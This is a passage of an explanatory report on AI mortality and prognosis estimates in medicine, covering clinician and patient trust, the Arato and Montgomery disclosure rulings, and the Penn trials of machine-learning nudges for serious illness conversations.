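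The AI's classification was a prediction about each patient, but it was a label rather than a probability, and real doctors have more information about their patients than a label. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, similarly found that clinicians' performance fell substantially when an AI gave incorrect recommendations, which they often couldn't tell from correct ones. More experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less.

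Some clinicians use an AI mainly when they are unsure. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), one participant accepted a treatment recommendation for a difficult case but dismissed another with "Yeah, I don't think so." This is sensible if the AI is reliable on difficult cases, but those are also the cases in which the doctor is least able to catch a mistake.

### Precise numbers and unwarranted rejection

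Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, found that people were more likely to believe risk estimates given as whole numbers, such as 78%, than those with decimals, such as 78.3%, even though decimals might seem more scientific. This does not establish whether people believe "78%" more than "about 80%".

Patients can remember a risk estimate without believing it. *Effect of interventions including provision of personalised cancer risk information*, a 2020 review, found that 87% of people could repeat their estimated risk of cancer immediately after receiving it. In one of the studies it covers, only 17% of the 102 people who remembered their figure thought it was their real risk, while 71% thought their risk was higher. Some may have known about a risk factor that the calculator left out, but most probably did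 not. The men in the Predict Prostate trial also overestimated their risk.

People may also reject an estimate because it comes from an AI. According to *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, an experiment by Juravle and others found that people trusted human doctors more than an AI, and that telling them the AI had outperformed the doctor barely changed this. Bracic and colleagues found that accuracy had a much larger effect, but every imaginary visit in their study involved AI. Information about accuracy may help people choose between AI systems without making them prefer one to a doctor.

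Doctors can also be dismissive of AI answers. In a small follow-up to the MIT study, three physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated them lower than doctors' answers. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, gave the AI's and doctors' answers ratings that weren't significantly different. Because the two groups were different people, knowing the source may not fully explain the difference in their ratings.

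People may think slightly less of doctors who disclose that they use AI. HealthDay's *Survey Reveals Public Has Negative Perceptions of Physicians Using AI* (2025) describes a study in which 1,276 adults rated invented advertisements for family doctors, some of which mentioned AI. The journal's own summary, JAMA Network Open's *Public perception of physicians who use AI* (2025), describes the effects as relatively small. General wariness of AI in health care is also growing. In a poll reported in HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026), 42% of Americans were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. People seldom know how accurate a given system is, so wariness isn't a mistake in itself, but it becomes one if it leads a patient to ignore a well-tested estimate in favour of a worse guess.

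### What patients and clinicians say about mortality estimates

Interviews involve people with a real stake in a prognosis, although they can't measure over-reliance. Mathur, Morrison and colleagues, in *Abstracts From PVRI 2026 Dublin* (2026), showed a dashboard called PHORA to 18 people: eight patients with pulmonary arterial hypertension (a life-threatening disease of the arteries in the lungs), eight leaders of support groups and two caregivers. The dashboard displays a patient's survival estimates and test results over time, and has a "what-if" feature for exploring how the estimate would change.

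Most participants had never seen a formal survival score and had been judging their outlook from measures such as how far they could walk in six minutes. They wanted to use the dashboard to make sense of their test results, to see whether they were getting better or worse, and to connect changes in medication with changes in survival. The survival figures also affected them psychologically.

People who want to connect medication with survival are at particular risk of relying too much on a model's estimate. A model can predict survival well without measuring a drug's effect, because doctors rarely choose treatments at random, and they did not do so for the men in Predict Prostate's data. A patient who changes "drug A" to "drug B" on the screen and sees a better survival estimate could easily mistake the difference for the benefit of switching.

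In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 patients with this aggressive brain cancer, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons about a model still in development. All three groups valued how much data the model could use but were uneasy about it replacing a surgeon's judgement. Some patients and caregivers feared that its predictions could take away hope. The researchers had told everyone that the model was 90% accurate at predicting life expectancy. A patient could misread this figure to mean that their own forecast is 90% certain.

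Doctors may have the more basic problem of not knowing what to do with the estimate. In 2023, hospitals in two Danish regions began a trial of CARDIAIHD, an algorithm that estimates the risk of death for patients admitted with acute ischaemic heart disease, such as a heart attack. Gjødsbøl and Svendsen (2026), in *Personlige prognoser*, observed cardiologists there. The algorithm created new uncertainty that the cardiologists had to interpret, and they sometimes struggled to see how its predictions should affect their decisions. The period the predictions covered did not always match the period the cardiologists were responsible for. A cardiologist deciding what to do before a patient is discharged may have little use for an estimate that extends well past that point.

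### Patients who bring an estimate from a chatbot

Some patients consult a chatbot before they see a doctor. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, most participants said this had maintained or strengthened their trust in doctors. One had feared that a stomach pain came from a virus in the news. The chatbot and the doctor both gave recent meals as a more likely cause, and the participant then found the doctor's view easier to accept. Others used a chatbot to understand a doctor's explanation that was too brief.

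Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the chatbot and the doctor may be relying on the same published information. The study also concerns diagnosis rather than prognosis. A chatbot can give a survival percentage that is not based on a validated prediction model, and the patient may not know which group of people the figure describes.

Suppose a chatbot tells the 71-year-old woman with heart failure that she has a 50% chance of living five years. If the death rate were constant, about 13 in 100 such people would die in the first year, whereas her doctor's model estimates about 25. The chatbot's figure might describe everyone with heart failure, including many who have never needed hospital treatment. Her doctor could ask to see her conversation with the chatbot, then explain that the model's estimate is based on people who, like her, have just gone home after hospital treatment.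 That would give her a reason to prefer her doctor's figure, which a general warning about chatbots would not.

### Which remedies have evidence

Showing an AI's confidence can help people match their trust in a prediction to its likely accuracy. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), a non-medical experiment, people trusted predictions more when they could see that the AI's confidence was above 80%. When confidence was not shown, they trusted high-confidence and low-confidence predictions about equally. But showing confidence also made people adopt the AI's predictions more often overall, and it can help only if the confidence figures are well calibrated. A risk estimate is already a probability, so the nearest equivalent is an uncertainty interval, whose effect on patients' trust is unsettled.

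The 2026 review found that explanations of how an AI reached its output often increased clinicians' trust in good systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice.

A more accurate AI can reduce over-reliance even if its users are no more careful. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared an AI agent, which can use software tools, with a non-agentic version. Physicians misplaced their trust less often with the agent, but they still relied on it in 49 cases where it was wrong and failed to rely on it in only five where it was right. If the agent made fewer mistakes, even physicians who accepted every output would have misplaced their trust less often.

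Bracic and colleagues found that putting a clinician in charge reassures patients. However, clinicians often fail to spot incorrect advice. Aranzazu Vinas recommends training in critical thinking, telling DHInsights in *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) that it reduces the tendency to see causes where there are none. The experiments with doctors tested neither this training nor an alternative design mentioned by Vinas and colleagues, in which doctors record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. A hospital could try this design with a prediction model by asking doctors to write down their own estimates first, then checking both estimates against what happened to the patients.

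## Arato and Montgomery: when the law requires a prognosis to be disclosed

A doctor who has a well-calibrated estimate and can explain it clearly may still be unsure whether the law requires them to offer it. Neither Arato nor Montgomery involved AI. Arato, a California case about a man with pancreatic cancer, comes closest to an answer because his family sued over his doctors' failure to give him a statistical forecast of survival, which is the kind of information a prediction model produces. Montgomery, the leading British case, concerns childbirth, but judges now apply its test to other kinds of treatment.

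### What Miklos Arato was told

In July 1980, a surgeon removing a failing kidney from Miklos Arato, a 42-year-old electrical contractor, found a tumour on the tail of his pancreas. The surgeon cut it out, tests confirmed it was cancer, and Arato went to a group of cancer specialists. At his first visit he filled in a questionnaire of about 150 questions. One asked whether he wanted to be told the truth about his condition or wanted the doctor to "bear the burden" for him, and he ticked the box for the truth.

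The specialists recommended chemotherapy with radiotherapy, a combination that had extended patients' lives by several months in experimental studies. According to the California Supreme Court's *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), the doctors testified that they had told Arato and his wife that most people with pancreatic cancer die of it, that he was at serious risk of a recurrence, and that a recurrence would be incurable. They also said they had explained that the treatment was unproven in cases like his and that he could refuse it. They did not tell him what share of patients survive, or for how long. His family later put the five-year survival rate at 5 to 10%.

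The doctors had several reasons for not telling Arato the figures. The surgeon thought he was too anxious to hear them. Melvin Avedon, Arato's chief oncologist, said such patients "wanted to be told the truth, but did not want a cold shower". The doctors also believed that the figures could destroy a patient's hope and predicted little about any one person. Avedon expected Arato to ask for more information if he wanted it, but in over 70 visits neither Arato nor his wife asked how long he had to live.

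Arato died a year and four days after the operation. His wife and children sued, arguing that if he had known the figures he would have refused the treatment, spent his last months in peace with them and put his affairs in order. Instead, they said, his business failed and his death led to large property and tax losses.

Arato's response to a newspaper report weakened their claim. In March 1981, he read that only 1% of men with pancreatic cancer live five years. He raised this with his oncologists, continued the chemotherapy and apparently changed nothing in his business or his will. But he had already been in treatment for months, and his wife testified that an oncologist had told him the statistics did not apply to his case. The oncologist denied saying this.

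The jury found for the doctors. An appeal court ordered a new trial, and the state's Supreme Court then unanimously restored the jury's verdict.

### The three holdings

The California Supreme Court held, first of all, that doctors have no duty "as a matter of law" to disclose statistical life expectancy. This means that leaving it out is not automatically a breach, and a jury has to decide each case on its facts. The court's reasoning had four steps:

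1. A doctor must disclose all information that is material to the patient's decision about a treatment.
2. Patients, illnesses and consultations vary so much that it is unwise to make any particular kind of information compulsory.
3. This applies especially to life expectancy, because figures from groups are "inherently unreliable" as a guide to one patient's fate. Arato's own tumour was unusual. His surgeon had found it by chance while it was still localised and had removed it with an apparently clear margin, whereas doctors usually find pancreatic cancer after it has spread.
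4. A jury is therefore better placed than an appeal court to decide whether a patient heard enough, and this jury had good evidence that Arato did.

Life expectancy can still be material. The judges noted that the trial judge's instructions had allowed the jury to find that Arato's doctors should have disclosed it. A different jury could reach that conclusion about a different patient.

The court also held that doctors have no duty to disclose a prognosis for non-medical purposes, such as helping a patient put their business affairs in order. Informed consent protects a patient's control over their own body, and a physician "is not the patient's financial adviser". Doctors still may not misrepresent a patient's condition.

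Finally, the court held that juries may hear expert evidence about what doctors normally tell patients in this situation. California doctors must always explain a treatment's known risks of death or serious harm, and must also disclose anything else a skilled practitioner would in the same circumstances. The court placed life expectancy under the second duty because it is not a risk of the treatment, and this made professional custom relevant. Two defence experts had testified that doctors should not give pancreatic cancer patients specific survival figures unless asked directly, while the family's expert had said that Arato should have received them.

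This part of the ruling is hard to reconcile with the court's insistence that it was keeping a test based on the patient's needs. In the Los Angeles Times' *Court Gives Doctors Leeway in Disclosures*, Marjorie Shultz, a law professor at Berkeley, complained that the ruling returned the decision about what to disclose to doctors. She cited a survey in which 85% of the public wanted realistic estimates of life expectancy even if the outlook was bleak, while only 41% of doctors said they would provide hard estimates. Ari Kleiman, a lawyer for Arato's doctors, told the paper that there might be a duty to give life expectancy figures if doctors commonly did so and the figures affected the choice of treatment.

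Custom can change quickly. The court's footnotes mention a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. By 1977, 97% said they routinely disclosed the diagnosis.

*Arato* is binding only in California. According to Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, roughly half of American states require physicians to disclose what a reasonable physician would, and the other half what a patient would find material. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, so a patient there might have no informed consent claim over a course of tablets.

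### Montgomery and the test of materiality

Nadine Montgomery, who was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, was expecting her first baby in 1999. Diabetic women tend to have larger babies, whose shoulders can get stuck during birth. This emergency, called shoulder dystocia, happens in 9 to 10% of vaginal births to diabetic mothers. In about 0.2% of these cases the baby suffers a nerve injury that can disable an arm, and in fewer than 0.1% a trapped umbilical cord causes cerebral palsy or death.

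Montgomery told her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan did not mention the risk of shoulder dystocia. She thought serious harm was very unlikely and that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was short of oxygen during the 12 minutes it took to deliver him. He has cerebral palsy.

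The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim because some expert witnesses considered McLellan's silence acceptable. Under the law at the time, a doctor was not usually negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported what they did or what they told patients. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule for the disclosure of risks and found in her favour. The court reasoned that it takes no medical expertise to decide whether to run the risks that a doctor has identified. The patient has to live with the result and may have non-medical reasons for their choice.

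Doctors in Britain must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risks in the treatment they recommend, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges took the second part from an Australian case in which a woman already blind in one eye faced a risk of losing sight in the other. The California judges held that Arato's request for the "truth" on a questionnaire did not increase his doctors' duty. His answer would probably have carried more weight under the British rule, since it would at least be evidence of what mattered to him.

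The UK Supreme Court refused to reduce materiality to a percentage. A risk's significance depends not only on its size but also on the nature of the harm, how it would affect the patient's life, how much the patient values the benefits of treatment, and what the alternatives are. Montgomery's case shows why a threshold would not work. Under a 1% threshold, McLellan would have had to mention shoulder dystocia but not the injuries it might cause the baby, which the Scottish courts had concentrated on. The Supreme Court thought shoulder dystocia was itself a serious enough emergency, since freeing the baby might involve cutting through a joint in the mother's pelvis.

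The judges considered several objections to their approach, including that consultations are too short for such discussions and that the outcomes of lawsuits would become harder to predict. They accepted the loss of predictability as a consequence of protecting patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid. In response to the objection about time, they thought a legal duty was needed to make hurried doctors stop and have the conversation.

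*Montgomery* does not expressly require doctors to disclose a prognosis. Its duty concerns the risks of treatment, not the chance of dying from the disease. But according to the judgment, the doctor's conversation with the patient should leave her understanding "the seriousness of her condition" and the expected benefits of each option. A patient can hardly judge the benefit of chemotherapy without some idea of what would happen without it. The information must also be comprehensible, so handing her a printout with "23.69%" on it would not be enough.

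### McCulloch and the options a patient never hears about

A doctor may use a prognosis to decide which treatments to offer, before discussing any risks. The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) gives doctors more freedom at this stage. Neil McCulloch had been in hospital twice with chest pain and died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that his cardiologist should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs. She had not considered them a reasonable treatment, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. The family lost because a responsible body of medical opinion supported her.

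The judges gave the example of a doctor who knows of ten possible treatments and decides that only four are reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports that decision, the doctor need not mention the other six. The doctor must still explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of all four, and of having no treatment if that is reasonable.

This could hide a prediction model's influence. Suppose a surgeon decides that an operation is unreasonable because a model gives the patient a 60% chance of dying within six months. If other responsible surgeons would agree, the surgeon may not have to mention the operation, and the patient may never learn that the estimate ruled it out. Patients have limited protection. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that judges can reject a body of medical opinion that has no logical basis.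 A judge might find no logical basis for relying on a model that nobody had checked for calibration.

In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court said that explaining a risk well may take skill, but that this does not make the decision whether to explain it a medical one. The British Medical Association later argued in *McCulloch* that discussing a prognosis is partly an exercise of professional skill. A hospital might use this to argue that doctors should decide whether to disclose a prognosis, but the court relied on the association's submission only in deciding who chooses the treatment options.

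### Whether a personalised estimate weakens Arato

The California court's third step, about group statistics, combines two different claims. One is that the published figures did not fit Arato because his tumour was unusual. The other is that no group figure can show what will happen to one person.

A good prediction model weakens the claim that general figures don't fit a particular patient. Arato's doctors set those figures aside because of where his tumour was, whether it had spread and whether the surgeon had removed it completely, and a model can include all three. If researchers have validated the model on patients like him, a doctor can't dismiss its estimate simply by saying that his case is different.

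Group figures still cannot tell a patient what will happen to them, as the disagreement between models in the ovarian tumour study showed. But that uncertainty does not justify withholding the figures, because if it did, doctors would never have to disclose any risk. The 9 to 10% risk in *Montgomery* was also a group figure, and nobody could have known beforehand whether Montgomery's own baby would get stuck. California doctors must disclose a treatment's risk of death even though that risk also comes from other patients' results.

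Disagreement between models is a better argument against requiring doctors to state a particular number. A law that required them to disclose "the" estimate would give too much importance to the choice of software. A law could still require them to explain that the outlook is serious and uncertain.

The rest of the reasoning in *Arato* would hold even if a model's predictions were perfect. Patients would still differ in what they needed to know, which is enough on its own to support leaving the decision to a jury. Doctors would also still not be their patients' financial advisers.

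AI is more likely to change the outcome of such cases through the holding on expert evidence. If oncologists start to share validated estimates routinely, experts could testify that a skilled practitioner would have done so, and a doctor who did not share one may lose. Sharing any estimate was still rare in the study of advanced cancer that The ASCO Post reported in 2021.

It is less clear whether a doctor must run a model to obtain a prognosis to disclose. In Britain, doctors must warn of risks they knew or should have known about, and medical opinion largely determines what they should have known. The law firm Kennedys suggests in *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence?* that *Montgomery* could in future grow into a duty to advise patients about AI options for diagnosis and treatment.

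### One patient under both sets of rules

Helen, an invented patient, is 58 and owns a bakery. She has just had surgery for pancreatic cancer, and her oncologist recommends six months of chemotherapy. Suppose randomised trials have shown that it lowers the hazard of death by a quarter. In a Cox model, this gives:

share alive with chemotherapy = (share alive without it)^0.75

The hospital's validated model gives Helen a 30% chance of being alive in two years without chemotherapy. Two other sound models give her 15% and 45%.

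| Model | Alive after two years without chemotherapy | Alive after two years with chemotherapy | Extra survivors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Hospital's model | 30% | 41% | 11 |
| Highest estimate | 45% | 55% | 10 |

The models' estimates of Helen's outlook differ by a factor of three, but their estimates of what chemotherapy would add are almost the same. This will not be true of every patient. If her chance of surviving without chemotherapy were 90%, the treatment would add only about two survivors per 100.

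In California, Helen's oncologist must explain the chemotherapy's risks of death and serious harm. Her chance of surviving the cancer counts as additional information, which her oncologist should share if skilled oncologists normally do. If they do not, she could still try to persuade a jury that the estimate was material. Her position would be stronger if she had asked how long she was likely to live, since even the defence experts in *Arato* made an exception for patients who ask directly. Her oncologist has no duty to give her a forecast to help her decide when to sell the bakery.

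Helen would also have to show that the silence made a difference. Under California's standard jury instruction, a doctor is liable only if a reasonably prudent person would have refused the treatment after hearing the missing information. With about ten extra survivors per 100, a jury might well conclude that a prudent person would have accepted it.

In Britain, Helen's options are chemotherapy and no chemotherapy. If both are reasonable, her oncologist must explain the advantages and disadvantages of each, which is hard to do without giving her at least a rough idea of her survival with and without treatment. Whether she should also hear the 30% figure depends on the facts. Suppose she has told the oncologist that she would not spend six months in treatment if she probably had less than two years to live. The oncologist then knows that her outlook matters to her, so it is likely to be material.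 The disagreement between the models is likely to be material too, because 45% and 55% are close to her threshold, while 15% and 24% are well below it.

The bakery could also matter if Helen would refuse chemotherapy so she could keep working while she felt well. *Montgomery* lets patients decide about treatment for non-medical reasons, but its duty concerns treatment, so it gives her no clear right to a forecast just to plan the bakery's sale. If she sued, the judge would consider what Helen herself would have chosen, not what a prudent person would have.

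Neither ruling settles whether the oncologist must mention that AI produced the estimate.

### Patients who do not want to know

The California and British judges agree that patients may decline this information. The judges in *Arato* said that a patient can validly waive the right to be informed, and those in *Montgomery* said that a doctor need not discuss the risks of treatment with someone who makes it clear that they would prefer not to.

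A doctor needs a stronger reason to withhold information from a patient who has not declined it. British doctors may withhold it if they reasonably believe that disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health. The UK Supreme Court called this a limited exception and said that doctors must not use it to stop patients from making choices the doctors disagree with. McLellan's fear that women would choose caesareans does not qualify. The anxiety Arato's surgeon described comes closer, but ordinary distress at bad news would probably not be enough.

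In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Canadian doctors training in family medicine about an imaginary AI tool that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left. The residents broadly favoured the tool but thought patients should decide whether to hear the result. One worried that a "ticking clock" would spoil the remaining time, while another welcomed the certainty of a "deadline" because it would help the doctor, patient and family to plan together.

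These residents were imagining a tool that was accurate by definition, which real tools are not. The word "deadline" shows how easily a doctor might turn an uncertain estimate into a date. Postill and colleagues suggest that such a tool should give a range rather than an exact number of weeks, and prompt doctors to ask whether the patient wants to know the estimate before sharing it. They also recommend that doctors start the tool when they need it, rather than have it run automatically for everyone.

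Most patients want to know their prognosis. In *Preferences for Communication About Prognosis Among Children With Cancer, Parents, and Oncologists*, the vast majority of those interviewed wanted prognostic information. Several did not, because they trusted their doctors, preferred to think about the short term or wanted to protect their emotional well-being. A few were unsure or wanted only some of the information. *What Is a Good Death in South Asia?* describes a study in Pakistan in which nearly a quarter of dialysis patients did not consider it very important to know their prognosis. Doctors therefore cannot safely assume that a particular patient wants what most patients want.

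Asking patients whether they want to know about a risk can itself reveal that risk. *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease* reports an objection by Karagianis about people with a sleep disorder that raises their risk of Parkinson's disease. To agree not to know about a risk, they must first understand that it exists, and by then they have learned part of what they wanted to avoid. A doctor can reduce this problem by asking every patient with a serious illness the same question, whatever the estimate. If the doctor asks only when the news is bad, patients can infer the bad news from being asked.

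### What professional guidance recommends

Guidance for doctors supports offering patients a prognosis without forcing it on them. Berz reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects them to explain when a diagnosis or outcome is uncertain. Doctors would therefore find it hard to justify withholding a prognosis just because it is uncertain, but the guidance does not require them to state a percentage.

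*Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* advises oncologists to respect a patient's refusal to hear the prognosis, even though it is hard to make informed decisions without understanding it accurately. Patients can ask a relative to receive the information and make decisions for them. The oncologist should check from time to time whether the patient still prefers not to know, particularly at important points in their care. A box ticked on a first visit, like Arato's, is a poor substitute for these checks.

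In *Navigating prognostic uncertainty with H.O.P.E*, older people with kidney disease similarly recommended that doctors ask patients whether they want a prognosis and how much they want to hear. Some, however, wanted the doctor to judge what a patient could cope with. A doctor can respect that wish too, as long as the patient has expressed it.

Helen's oncologist could say, "I have some information about how long people in your situation tend to live. Some people want the numbers, some want a general idea, and some would rather not discuss it. What would you prefer?" Even if Helen would rather not discuss it, she has to decide about chemotherapy. The oncologist can tell her that for every 100 people who have it, about 10 more are alive after two years than would be without it. That describes the benefit without revealing whether her own chance of surviving two years is nearer 15% or 45%.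 The oncologist can offer to discuss her prognosis again when her next scan is due.

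## The Penn cancer trial: mortality predictions sent to doctors, not patients

Most patients with cancer die without a documented conversation about their goals and the treatment they want. In 2019, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried to change this with a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 180 days. They used it to decide which patients to remind doctors about, and did not give patients the estimates. Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) reported the first results in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*.

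The reminders were about serious illness conversations, which are structured talks about prognosis, goals and wishes with a patient who may be near the end of life. Every clinician in the trial had already trained with a standard guide to these conversations.

### How the alerts worked

The trial used the model that Manz's team had tested on 24,582 cancer patients. The model uses 559 items from the electronic record and has an AUROC of 0.89, according to *Trajectories of mortality risk among patients with cancer and associated end-of-life utilization*. Every Thursday it estimated the risk of death for each patient with an appointment in the following week.

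Each clinician then received a weekly email with a link to a list of up to six patients with the highest estimated risk, excluding anyone below 10%. The email also showed how many conversations the clinician had recorded in the past four weeks and how that compared with their colleagues. On the morning of a listed patient's appointment, the clinician received a text message suggesting a conversation, unless the clinician had opted out or the patient had already had one in the past two months.

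These people appeared on the list as patients "who may benefit from" a conversation. Manz and colleagues describe the list as containing names, the dates of earlier conversations and a box for opting out, but no percentages. A doctor could therefore have acted on the alert without seeing the patient's estimated risk.

This is a sensible way to use the model. Physician's Weekly reports that the model was well calibrated for patients with a risk of 10% or less but overestimated the risk of those above 10%, the group it flags. Choosing six names only requires ranking patients well by risk, but a doctor who read the percentage out to a flagged patient would probably have overstated that patient's risk.

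Clinicians did not always agree with the model about which patients to flag. Parikh, Manz and colleagues (2019) had described the model in *Machine Learning Approaches to Predict 6-Month Mortality Among Patients With Cancer*, after developing it and asking clinicians about the patients it flagged. The clinicians thought 100 of 171 were suitable for a conversation in the coming week, according to DocWire News' *Predicting Short-term Mortality in Cancer Patients*.

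### The rise in conversations

The trial covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine clinics and used a stepped-wedge design, in which clinics start at different times in a random order. No clinic had the alerts for the first four weeks. Every four weeks after that, two more of the eight clinic groups started, until all had the alerts. The researchers could compare each clinic with itself before the alerts and with clinics still waiting. The model ran at the waiting clinics without sending alerts, so the researchers knew which patients it would have flagged.

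| Appointments with | Conversation recorded, before alerts | Conversation recorded, with alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 77 of 2,125 (3.6%) | 304 of 1,999 (15.2%) |
| Other patients | 78 of 10,045 (0.8%) | 328 of 11,890 (2.8%) |

Recorded conversations with flagged patients became about four times as common, which is a large effect for a few emails and texts. But doctors still recorded no conversation at 85% of flagged appointments. The researchers counted conversations from notes in one section of the medical record. Some doctors may have talked to patients without filing a note there, and the alerts may have made others more careful about filing one.

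### Why the trial cannot separate the model from the reminders

Each clinic received the emails, the list and the texts together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The model may have helped by finding patients whom doctors would have overlooked. Or the texts may have worked simply because they arrived on the right morning, in which case any reasonable list of names would have worked as well. Comparison with colleagues may also have contributed, although clinicians had already been getting weekly emails comparing their numbers with other people's for about a year before the trial.

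Conversations also became more than three times as common among patients who were not on the list, although nobody sent texts about them. These patients account for over half of the conversations recorded while the alerts were running. Manz and colleagues suggest that doctors had become used to thinking about mortality risk. Whether or not that is the reason, the model's selection of patients can't directly explain this part of the increase.

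In percentage points, though, the rise was almost six times as large among flagged patients, so a reminder about a specific person probably did matter. It is still unknown whether the model selected those patients better than a simpler method would have. To find out, researchers would have to remind some doctors about patients selected by the model and others about patients selected by, say, cancer stage.

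### Care near the end of life

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks, until April 2020, and included 20,506 patients. The effect on conversations lasted, and doctors recorded one at 13.5% of flagged appointments. The researchers also looked at the care of patients who had died.

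| Among patients who died | Before alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Received cancer drugs in the last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Were in intensive care in the last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolled in a hospice | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Fewer patients received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last two weeks of life, when treatment has little time to help, but the alerts had no detectable effect on intensive care, deaths in hospital or hospice use.

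Even the fall in late treatment is less certain than it looks. Before the alerts, 24 of 231 patients received late treatment, compared with 72 of 957 with them, an odds ratio of about 0.7. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and time period, the odds ratio was 0.25, so most of the estimated benefit comes from the adjustment. Every clinic had the alerts from week 17 onwards, so no clinics without them remained for comparison, and the last weeks of follow-up fell in the first wave of covid-19. Among flagged patients, the ones the texts were about, late treatment fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, and that difference was not significant.

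Most of the 2,261 flagged patients were still alive at the end of the study; 795 (35%) had died. Of the 1,417 patients who died, 622 (44%) had not been flagged, so a doctor who talked only to flagged patients would have missed many who needed the conversation.

The researchers did not measure the patients' mood or quality of life, so it is unknown whether the extra conversations helped them, though in an earlier trial, giving clinicians the same conversation guide reduced anxiety and depression among patients with cancer.

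### What later trials found

Penn went on to use the alerts routinely. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues then tested two additions to them in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (2024). All 4,450 patients in the trial had an estimated risk of death of at least 10%, and all their doctors received the text alerts. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to receive weekly comparisons with colleagues, and some patients to receive, before their appointment, a three-question survey about their wishes.

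| Added to the texts | Patients with a recorded conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% |
| Comparison with colleagues | 11.5% |
| Patient survey | 11.5% |
| Both | 14.1% |

Comparing doctors with their colleagues had no effect on its own, so it is a less likely explanation for the 2019 result. The combination helped a little, but the result was only just statistically significant (P = 0.049). Referrals to palliative care and aggressive treatment near death did not change significantly. Every doctor in the trial received reminders based on the model, so Takvorian and colleagues could not test the model's own contribution either.

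A trial at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee suggests that a trained model may not be essential. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) used a points score based on national guidelines to identify 562 patients with advanced cancer who were eligible for palliative care. At some clinics, a nurse phoned these patients to offer an appointment unless their doctor gave a reason not to within 48 hours. Within 12 weeks, 44% of patients at those clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% at the other clinics.

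This effect is much larger than Penn's, probably because the Tennessee oncologists didn't have to do anything, while busy oncologists at Penn had to start a difficult conversation. Late cancer treatment fell in Tennessee too (6 of 92 patients who died, compared with 14 of 87). Patients did not report a better quality of life or feeling more heard, although only about half of those who answered the first survey were still responding after 24 weeks.

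Other studies suggest that prompting clinicians leads to more conversations, but the increase is smaller than Penn's fourfold rise. Poco, Shah and Malhotra (2026), in *Enhancing goals of care discussions*, reviewed 51 studies of prompts to clinicians, from posters to electronic alerts. In the randomised trials, the odds ratio for a recorded discussion was 2.20, which would raise the number of patients having one from 10 in 100 to about 20. The reviewers rated none of the 16 randomised trials as having a low risk of bias. Only five of 19 studies found an increase in palliative care referrals.

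Epic, which makes medical records software, supplies an End of Life Care Index that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, tested the index on patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford. Various medical centres were already using it, but the researchers knew of no earlier independent validation.

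### The consent waiver

Nobody asked the patients in the Penn trial for their consent. The university's review board waived the requirement because the study evaluated a health system's own initiative and posed minimal risk to clinicians and patients.

The waiver seems reasonable. The main risk was that a false alarm might lead to an upsetting conversation, and the doctor could always decide against having it. When Takvorian and colleagues contacted 2,267 patients directly, only eight reported concerns. But such a waiver covers participation in research and does not settle whether doctors who use these alerts in ordinary care should tell patients about them.

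### Whether the law requires disclosure

Cohen concludes that doctors in the United States will not generally be liable for failing to tell patients that AI helped them form a treatment recommendation. Doctors also draw on what they remember of lectures, on journal articles and on their last 30 patients, and no court expects them to list these. The argument is even stronger for the Penn alerts, which only suggested whom to talk to, so doctors would probably not be liable for failing to mention them.

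Cohen allows for some exceptions, though he doubts patients would always win even in those cases. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when the patient asks is in the weakest position. A claim is also more plausible if the AI effectively made the decision. That was not the case at Penn, where doctors recorded a conversation at only 15% of flagged appointments.

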